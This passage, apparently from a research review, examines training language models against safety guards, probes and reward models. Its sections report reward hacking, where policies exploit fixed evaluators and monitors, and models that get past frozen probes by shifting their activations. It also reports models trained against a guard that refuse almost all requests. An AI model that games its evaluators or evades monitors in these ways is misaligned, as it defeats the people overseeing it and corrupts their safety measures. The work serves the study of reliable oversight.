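The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provides part of this comparison. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with a reward of 1 if their guard called the response safe and 0 otherwise. They also tried a hybrid reward, which used a helpfulness score but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the team used other models as judges so that the guard wouldn't grade its own pupil. These are the results with the model's reasoning mode off:

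| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Reward for passing the guard | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The model trained only to pass the guard learned to refuse, and both judges rated its responses almost perfectly safe. This is evidence against the claim that training to avoid blocks produces borderline text. However, the guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that reasonable policies could classify as safe or unsafe, and the team counted it as a failure. Borderline responses received no reward, which created a safety margin that a plain pass-or-fail filter lacks.

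The hybrid reward looks more like the case that Ball and Haupt worry about. Before training, Qwen3-235B judged 52.5% of the responses not safe and WildGuard judged 35.3% not safe. After training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%. Training therefore removed most of the harmful text that a guard could detect and left proportionally more of what only the larger judge flagged. This pattern could come from borderline text, a blind spot that WildGuard and the Qwen guard share, or a judge that is too strict.

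OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes another way to discourage both refusals and harmful answers. The method gives a high reward only to responses that are both safe and helpful, and a clearly unsafe response gets zero however helpful it is. The model can still get a good reward on a risky request if it offers a safe alternative. Under Boundary Guidance, by contrast, blatantly harmful text is acceptable as long as the filter will catch it.

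One of Ball and Haupt's experiments shows the danger of relying on the filter in this way. For prompts that Llama Guard 2 had labelled unsafe, they rewarded models for writing responses that were more obviously unsafe, hoping the filter would catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses, up from 33, but it still missed some. Harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.52.

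### Robots trained with the filter on

Robotics researchers have compared agents that learn with a safety filter to agents that get one only at deployment, a comparison that is missing for text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a robot's safety filter usually replaces the proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies a safety condition, rather than blocking it outright.

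A common condition uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $t$ now stands for time and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one half a metre away at up to 0.5. If the policy asks for 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 2.

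In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area. Their filter plans ahead to check that the drone can still reach a safe state after each action. Some agents trained without the filter. Others trained with it, started only from safe positions, and were penalized whenever it corrected them. The team trained each kind of agent five times and tested it from 100 starting points. A perfect flight scores 250.

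| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty ten times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter at deployment lowered the ordinary agent's score by 22 points, partly because of chattering, in which the agent repeatedly pushes toward a limit and the filter repeatedly pushes it back. The agent trained with the filter and a small correction penalty flew more smoothly and scored 14 points higher. An agent trained without the filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, came within 4 points of that score, so most of the gain did not require training with the filter. Scores varied by about 14 points between runs and starting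 positions, so a difference of 4 is small.

Tests on a real drone gave a similar result. The ordinary agent scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, the penalised one 311.7 and the best filter-trained one 316.1, with five flights each. Training with the filter therefore helped mainly by teaching the agent about the limits, and a well-chosen penalty taught it nearly as much. The filter's clearer advantage was that the agent broke the limits far less often while learning.

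An agent trained with a filter can also come to depend on it. With the small correction penalty, the drone's score fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the team removed the filter. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 test layouts. An agent trained with only a filter reached its goal 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off, below the 51.4% for an agent with no safety training. Adding a reward for proposing safe actions raised success without the filter to 92.7%. The team then used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter.

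A policy can also be prepared for a filter that is not used in its training. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. When a filter steers such an arm around an obstacle, the arm can end up in positions the demonstrations didn't cover and then fail at its task. The team kept the number of demonstrations the same but had people complete the task along more varied paths. The share of trials completed safely rose from zero to as much as 90%. Because the filter was not involved in training, the method might still work after an engineer replaces the filter.

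### The theorem and its limits

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a perfect filter does not reduce the performance a safe agent can eventually reach. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. It therefore leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so an agent training with the filter can still find that policy. No policy can do better under the filter, because every executed action is safe. The guarantee requires the same filter at deployment, an environment whose rules don't change, and training that starts from safe states.

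In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow prevented every violation. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than the methods without a filter. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the others. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two robots. In its simulated game, four-legged robots that kept the same learned filter in training and deployment beat robots using eight rival methods. But the comparison is with other kinds of safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a filter late.

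A learned filter loses the formal guarantee, as *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges about its own deployed controller. Text filters are all learned, and while an engineer can define the distance to a wall exactly, nobody has an exact definition of harmful text to check these filters against. A robot that trains against an accurate filter learns where the real limits are, but a chat model that trains against a text filter may learn the filter's mistakes instead.

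The best behaviour near the filter's limit also differs between robots and chat models. A drone with a reliable filter can fly right up to the edge of the permitted area, and often should, because the filter locates that edge accurately. Boundary Guidance trains a chat model to stay away from the filter's threshold because a text filter's judgements are uncertain there. The robot results therefore support training with the filter that will be used, but provide little evidence about whether a chat model should avoid that filter's threshold.

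Blocking is also much cruder than correcting an action. When a filter slows a robot, the robot continues its task and learns from what happens next. A chat filter usually discards the whole answer and has no obvious nearest safe answer to replace it with. Its pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show the model which sentence caused the block or how close the answer came to passing.

*SAFTER* (Cinun, 2026) shows how much such information can matter. Cinun trained a simulated four-legged robot by calculating how each change in its proposed action would change the action the filter allowed. In the wall example, raising the proposed speed from 3 to 4 metres per second has no effect, because the filter still allows only 2. When Cinun instead assumed that every change passed through in full, the robot's success rate in an unfamiliar environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. A chat model's developer can't make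 the same calculation for a block, because small changes to an answer usually leave the verdict the same. The risk score gives more guidance, but following it closely also exposes the model to the filter's errors.

Dependence on the filter probably carries over from robots to chat models. A chat model that has learned to rely partly on its filter for safety could become more dangerous if the filter fails or a developer uses the model without it. The robot studies suggest an easy check, which is to test the trained model both with and without the filter. Ball and Haupt graded only the filtered system, so their results can't show how safe the chat models were on their own.

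## Updating the evaluator while the model trains

A chat model trained against a fixed evaluator can exploit the same mistakes throughout the run. Developers can instead update the evaluator at intervals, using the model's current outputs. Each update needs a source of correct information about those outputs. Researchers have used new human labels, automatic answer checks, fresh activations for texts that people had already labelled, and even unlabelled samples. How much updating helps depends heavily on which of these is available.

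### New human labels during training

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, using a reward predictor that learned from human comparisons between clips of the agents' behaviour. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the beginning, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones, and the predictor learned only part of the reward.

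Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the idea to a 52-billion-parameter chat model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward model was least reliable on the responses it scored highest, which training makes more common. They therefore collected new comparisons from the latest policy, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy from the original starting point.

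Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the original data. But the updated version also had about 20% more data and better training settings, and its reward model could process texts twice as long. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and compared another pair of runs, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained with the newer data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) separated the effects more carefully. The team replaced human annotators with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The team then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly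 every setup with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the same point kept scores above zero at similar divergences, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest batch of labels. That batch was no larger than the first, so the improvement must have come from which policies' responses were labeled.

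Keeping all four batches worked better still, but it also gave the reward model up to four times as many labels. Training a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy would show how much of the extra gain comes simply from having more labels. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although some ways of combining them worked well with larger reward models.

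In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, updating the reward model did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When they continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of choosing labels, a policy restarted each round kept improving. They attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A policy that has put nearly all its probability on a few kinds of response seldom samples a better one, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce.

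Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setup. A developer therefore can't treat one or two updates as a permanent fix and should keep an early checkpoint of the policy to return to.

### When an answer checker supplies the labels

Collecting human labels during training is slow, but some tasks have answers that a program can check. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used such a program to update a reward model at every training step. Their method has two stages:

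1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each maths problem. The reward model scores them with the reference answer in view, and the update raises the probability of solutions that score above the group's average.
2. A rule-based program called Math-Verify identifies solutions whose final answer matches the reference, and the method picks one of them at random. An assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, which Math-Verify also checks. The reward model then trains on the pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

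Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a fixed reward model and with using Math-Verify's verdict directly as the reward. In each case, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy on 10,000 problems. The Cooper and fixed runs started with the same reward model.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average over five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.63% | 54.93% |
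| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 57.48% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% |
| Cooper | 58.05% | 58.02% |

(The paper gives the fixed reward model's average as 38.91%, but its five scores average 29.17%.)

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Accuracy may have kept falling afterwards, which would explain the much lower 29.70% in the results table. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. A small Llama model showed the same pattern, averaging 24.80% with the fixed reward model and 42.69% with Cooper.

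Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but each update also brought in verdicts from Math-Verify, which the run with the fixed reward model didn't use. Training on Math-Verify alone, without a learned reward model, also avoided the collapse. Cooper beat it on MATH500 by half a percentage point, or two or three problems out of 500. When the team rounded Cooper's rewards to zero or one, its score fell to 57.15%, slightly below Math-Verify's.

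Math-Verify alone gave most of Cooper's benefit in these experiments, although there was good reason to expect a larger advantage from Cooper. In a separate test, 345 of the 360 solutions that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because of unusual formatting. Cooper sensibly relies on Math-Verify only when it accepts an answer, and uses the reward model to judge the rest.

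A researcher could isolate the effect of joint updating by keeping Cooper's schedule but replacing Math-Verify's labels with the reward model's own judgements. If the collapse returned, that would show that the correct labels had been preventing it. This test matters for open-ended writing, which has no equivalent of Math-Verify. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tasks with clear answers.

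The reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled solutions, also can't explain why one run succeeded and the other collapsed. Accuracy stayed near 89.7% while Cooper updated the reward model, and the fixed reward model scored 89.42%. Cooper makes its wrong examples by rewriting correct solutions, so it doesn't train the reward model directly on the responses that fool it. The updates must teach the reward model something more general about correct and incorrect solutions in the policy's current style.

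### Probes that follow the activations

Probes that score labelled texts are easier to update because a developer can refit them to the changed model's activations without new labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested whether refitting makes probes safe to train against.

For the tests of harmfulness, the team used two models that readily complied with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed, and the other was Mistral 7B, which had never been trained to refuse. The probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses in a public dataset. At each step, the language model wrote responses to both kinds of prompt, and the team trained it to lower

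$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1+z_k(h_t)\big)\;+\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the model's responses, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score from probe $k$, which is positive for harmful text. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss for that probe, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The KL term penalizes changes to the model's answers in ordinary, harmless conversations.

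The team compared three ways of handling the probes. Frozen probes never changed, continuously updated probes kept training from their current weights after every change to the language model, and retrained probes started again from scratch each time. The labelled texts stayed the same throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of updating the probes as the activations changed.

With frozen probes, the probes' part of the loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a response helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. With continuously updated probes, the models became much less harmful, and their scores on general tests stayed close to the original. Retrained probes gave similar results, so refitting the probes in some form seems to be the main requirement.

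The activations show that training got around the frozen probes by lowering the scores for harmful and harmless text together, while the two groups remained easy to separate. As a simplified example, suppose harmful text scores +2 on average and harmless text −2. If training moves all the activations so that every score drops by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The loss is zero at both averages, but the model can still write the same harmful text as before.

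A refitted probe moves its threshold along with the activations, so shifting all the activations no longer lowers the loss. The loss then falls only if the activations on the model's responses become more like those on harmless text. Over training, the updated linear probes rotated by as much as 90°. Tsatsos found that a safety direction rotated by only 17° to 35° after ordinary retraining, though the two studies measured the directions differently.

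The same method made a model more honest. The team trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a group of non-linear probes, and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. With 100 prompts, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.10, so the ranking of the two groups is uncertain. The team also used MASK to choose the best checkpoint, which probably makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new prompts.

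Some of the improvement in safety came with lower-quality responses. The models explicitly refused harmful requests in at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. Sometimes they changed the subject, as when the retrained Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were empty or disrupted, particularly from Mistral. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but gives no example of a good refusal, and garbled text can satisfy it. In the honesty experiment, the model's answers on MASK remained coherent.

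Training against probes could also make later monitoring harder, by teaching a model to hide what the probes detect. To check for this, the team trained new linear probes on the finished models. On models trained with updated probes, the new probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For honesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Linear probes could therefore still detect both properties after training.

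New probes worked just as well on the models trained against frozen probes, which were still harmful. A high AUROC for a new probe therefore shows that monitoring remains possible, not that training improved the model's behaviour. The tests also used labelled texts that the finished model had not written. A model might represent text it reads differently from text it writes, so a developer should also test new probes on labelled samples of the model's own output. The runs were short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and longer training might produce models that evade the updated probes.

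### Adapting a reward model to unlabelled outputs

Updating a reward model to judge new responses normally requires new labels. Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid this by reweighting the old labels, and others have used unlabelled samples from the current policy. An early method, *MetaRM* (2024), trained the reward model to give different scores to the new policy's responses while staying accurate on its original preference data. But a reward model can give two responses very different scores and still rank the worse one higher.

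*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method that makes old and new responses look alike to the reward model. A language model turns each response into a vector, and each of two small networks takes that vector as input. One network gives the reward and learns from the old labelled pairs. The other, called the critic, learns to tell old responses from new ones. The language model learns to produce vectors that are as hard as possible for the critic to tell apart, while keeping the rewards accurate on the old pairs.

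The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one set to match the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

$$\text{error on new responses} \;\le\; \text{error on old responses} + \tfrac{1}{2}K\,W_1,$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change from one response to a nearby one. This motivates the method's two aims, which are to keep the error on old responses low and to bring the two sets closer together.

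The test of DIAL during reinforcement learning used XSTest, counting a response as correct if it answered a safe prompt or refused an unsafe one. After each pass of PPO, DIAL adapted the reward model to responses sampled from the current policy. The comparison run started with the same reward model and labelled data but kept the reward model frozen. Over three random seeds, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster and did better on held-out prompts.

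The result suggests that unlabelled samples can be useful, but the test involved a simple choice between answering and refusing. Making two sets of responses look alike doesn't guarantee that good responses in one set are matched with good responses in the other. Wu and Choudhury give the example of an odd-one-out task. If the old data always show a vegetable among fruits and the new data a fruit among vegetables, the reward model could learn the rule "not fruit" and match good responses in one set with bad responses in the other.

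Overoptimisation could cause a similar error. Half of the responses in the old data are preferred and half are rejected. If the policy has drifted so far that 90% of its responses exploit a flaw, forcing those responses to match the old data would place many of them next to preferred ones. DIAL therefore seems best suited to changes in style or language, where the mix of good and bad responses stays about the same. A developer would have to label at least some of the new responses to confirm that the mix hasn't changed much.

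### New faults after a repair

New labels can correct known mistakes in a reward model but still leave others for training to exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a policy and an evaluator adapt to each other, they may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

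They first trained the model against a fixed reward model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was based on psychologists' preferences. In both tasks, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic".

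The team's method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their rewards, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list. The training reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y),$$

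where $n_t(x,y)$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the response. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it. These updates run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
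| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policy, prompts and reward model were the same in each pair of runs, so the penalties explain the difference. The penalties slowed the decline but did not completely stop it. About half of the late improvement in counselling came from the part of the benchmark that rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated formulas, which the penalties target quite directly. But the scores for clinical accuracy, ethics, assessment and the relationship with the patient also improved.

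Baldo and colleagues then asked whether retraining the reward model would permanently solve the problem. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling run, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalties and a rejected response that triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, refitted the reward model and trained a new policy. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the faults that Dynalize found in this run were new.

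Removing one flaw in a reward model can make another worse. Suppose a reward model scores replies with opening A 0.50 too high and those with opening B 0.45 too high, and the starting policy uses each in one reply out of 10,000. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy would use A in 55% of replies and B in 20%. If the developer corrects the score for A alone, the share of replies with B rises to 45%, because A no longer takes up more than half of the replies.

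In the retraining experiment, the team refitted the reward model only once, between two runs, and then froze it again. The new labels came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores, with no new judgements from psychologists. To be preferred, a reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs could reinforce any flaws that the penalties had missed. The result is strong evidence against relying on a single repair, but the experiment didn't test repeated updates with fresh human labels, which Bai and colleagues used.

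Test accuracy was not a useful guide here either. The original reward model scored 78.48% and the retrained one 78.61% on the same test set, although they led to largely different faults.

Dynalize's list of penalties is part of the reward, so changing the list updates the evaluator during training. Dynalize's success therefore supports frequent updating, and the failed repair shows the risk of stopping. It is still unclear how much the timing matters. A run that applied all 20 counselling penalties from the first step would show whether the list must keep changing or only needs to be long enough. Penalties can also address only habits that a language model detects in written responses, and it can detect them only after they have begun to spread.

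### Rewards that work for only one policy

Updating a reward model during training can keep it accurate for the policy being trained without making it suitable for training any other. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in three Atari games, where new agents exploited reward models that earlier agents had trained with successfully. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later investigated the causes in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

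They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from scratch. The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of feedback, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each.

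The longer the first agent trained, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that an agent that quickly becomes good supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward model would then get few examples of the stages between falling over and running well, which a new agent has to pass through. The effect did not appear in their simpler grid environments.

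In one of those grid environments, an agent earned reward by staying in an inner room. The first agents rarely left the room, so the reward model had little data about the outside and sometimes gave it very high scores by accident. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models solved the problem, because their accidental high scores rarely coincided. Averaging barely affected the first agents, so a developer who tested only those would not have known that it helped.

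These are small tasks with simple rewards, and a chat model starts from a competent base model rather than random behaviour. Wolf and colleagues found that a reward model fitted only to the latest policy's responses could still guide a policy restarted from the beginning, but one fitted to responses from all the rounds guided it better. That is consistent with the explanation from HalfCheetah. A developer who updates a reward model should keep the old comparisons in the training data. Before reusing the reward model for another model, the developer should train a new policy against it and check the results.

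Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with reuse. They started with a human-written reward, $r_{\mathrm{proxy}}$, learned a correction, $g$, and trained the agent on $r_{\mathrm{proxy}} + g$. In each round, they trained a policy on the current reward and collected preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. They then refitted the correction to all the preferences collected so far.

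More than one correction to the reward will usually fit a given preference. In one task, self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's entry ramp because this raised the average speed of the traffic already on the road. Suppose the written reward gives blocking the ramp 10 and letting cars merge 8, but people prefer merging. Raising the reward for merging by 3 or lowering the reward for blocking by 3 would both fit that preference. The method favours lowering the reward for the bad behaviour, and it also discourages changes where the written reward already matches people's preferences. Without these rules, the correction tended to reward the reference policy's mediocre actions too.

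Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world, with simulated preferences and three random seeds. In all four, it matched or beat every rival method, including those that learned a reward from scratch. The repaired rewards also reliably trained new policies from different random seeds, unlike many of the reward models from HalfCheetah. The written reward may help by giving sensible scores in situations that the preferences don't cover, and the reference policy adds examples of behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

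Training for longer with the repaired reward held constant was a harder test. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The original insulin reward had put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and training policies for longer than those used in the repair evidently exposed errors that the preferences had not.

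The team's theory guarantees that the trained policy will do at least as well as the reference policy if a further round of repair no longer changes the trained policy, and the preferences are free of noise and cover every relevant pair of behaviours. The guarantee does not cover a policy that keeps changing under extra training. A repaired evaluator therefore needs testing over a run at least as long as the one planned, with fresh labels on the behaviour that appears near the end.

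## Shared weights or an independent evaluator

A developer can build an evaluator from the deployed model's own layers or from a different model. A shared evaluator uses the activations that the deployed model already computes to produce text, so it adds little to the running cost. The developer can also refit it at each release by running the old labelled texts through the new model. An independent evaluator usually costs more, but it may catch mistakes that a model closely related to the deployed model would share.

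### A guard inside the chat model

Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, made one network serve as both a chat model and its guard, mainly so that it would fit on a phone. A chat model turns the tokens $x$ into vectors $\phi(x)$, passes them through its transformer layers $f$, and predicts the next token with an output head $h_{\mathrm{chat}}$. The guard uses the same vectors and layers, but adds a small adapter that changes $f$ into $f'$, and ends in a classifier instead:

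$$\text{chat: } h_{\mathrm{chat}}(f(\phi(x))), \qquad \text{guard: } h_{\mathrm{guard}}(f'(\phi(x))).$$

The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at a rank of 8 together hold about 65,500. Training changes only the adapter and the new classifier. With the adapter switched off, the chat model gives exactly the same answers as before, so adding the guard can't make them worse.

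On Llama 2 7B, the shared guard added 4.2 million parameters, compared with 6.74 billion for the separate Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 exchanges from a public chatbot demo, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for a fully fine-tuned version of Llama Guard. On a second dataset of 1,680 prompts, the shared guard ranked prompts as well as Llama Guard did (0.83 against 0.82), but its threshold was evidently poorly set, because it caught only 34% of the harmful prompts while Llama Guard caught 73%.

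Sharing weights didn't prevent the guard's score from dropping when the training and test data came from different datasets. A guard built on Llama 3 8B scored 0.90 on ToxicChat after training on ToxicChat, but 0.39 after training on the second dataset. When tested on the second dataset, the guard scored only 0.01 lower after training on ToxicChat than after training on the second dataset itself.

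LoRA-Guard saves memory more than computation, because the adapter changes the activations and the guard has to process the text again from the first adapted layer. The experiments don't test whether a guard judges its host model's responses better than another model's, since ToxicChat's responses came from Vicuna and the other dataset has no responses.

### Reusing the computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested monitors at Anthropic that reuse the chat model's computation to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Some monitors were linear probes, and others were retrained copies of the chat model's last layer. The team trained every monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. For comparison, they also trained separate classifiers from smaller models in the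 same family.

They measured recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the chat model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe on each token, with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
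| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |
| Full-size model retrained as a classifier | 100% | Best |

The compute figures for the one-layer monitor and the two probes that need the least compute are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one.

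A monitor that uses little compute can also select which prompts to send to one that uses more. If a probe uses 0.1% of a full-size classifier's compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to it, the average compute per harmless prompt is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the classifier's. In the experiments, pairing the full-size classifier with a moving-average probe or a retrained layer took less than a tenth of the compute of the classifier alone, with little loss of accuracy.

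These results are a good reason to reuse layers, but mostly because doing so saves computation. The retrained layer sat on top of a much larger network than the separate classifiers had, and the researchers attribute its performance on unfamiliar prompts to that network's size. A layer on top of another large model might have done as well. The monitors also judged only prompts, not the chat model's own writing.

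### Refusals and cost in production

Anthropic later put a probe into a full filtering system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used separate classifiers, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Refusals on production traffic |
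|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One separate classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small separate classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a separate classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

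Two changes explain most of the last reduction in compute. The small first classifier used about 77% of the third system's compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none lowers the total from 27.8 to 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, instead of about 10%, lowers it further to 3.5. If the previous generation added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the first version did, the new system adds less than 1%.

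The improvement in refusals is less clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts its 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but the older figure represents only about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. On the newer traffic, the previous generation refused 0.073%, and the two other systems, which had no probe, refused slightly less than the probe system. Per million requests, the probe system would refuse 500 and the third system 360. The paper doesn't report how many of these refusals were correct. The probe therefore saved compute but didn't lower the refusal rate, which was already low.

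### Recognising a prompt and answering it anyway

An evaluator can share every weight with a chat model and still flag prompts that the chat model answers unsafely. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-7B was asked to classify a set of unsafe prompts and labelled 84% of them as unsafe, compared with 56% for Llama Guard. It wrongly flagged only 2% of ordinary exam questions. When the same model answered the unsafe prompts directly, about half of its responses were unsafe.

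If both figures cover the same prompts, the model must have recognised many of the prompts it answered unsafely. It failed to recognise only 16% of the prompts, so even if it answered all of those unsafely, it must have recognised at least another 34% and still answered them unsafely.

A small network reading the activation at the prompt's last token did slightly better than asking the model, catching 87% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 1% of exam questions. A larger classifier that read every token caught 95% but flagged 15% of the exam questions, apparently because it had overfitted to its training prompts. Simple probes worked well from about the language model's middle layers onward.

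The information was therefore present in the model, but training hadn't reliably connected it to refusing. A monitor can use that information even when the model doesn't act on it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues propose switching on a safety adapter only for prompts that the classifier flags. Applying the adapter to every prompt cut unsafe responses from 50% to 3% but lowered exam scores.

### A reward made from the model's own probabilities

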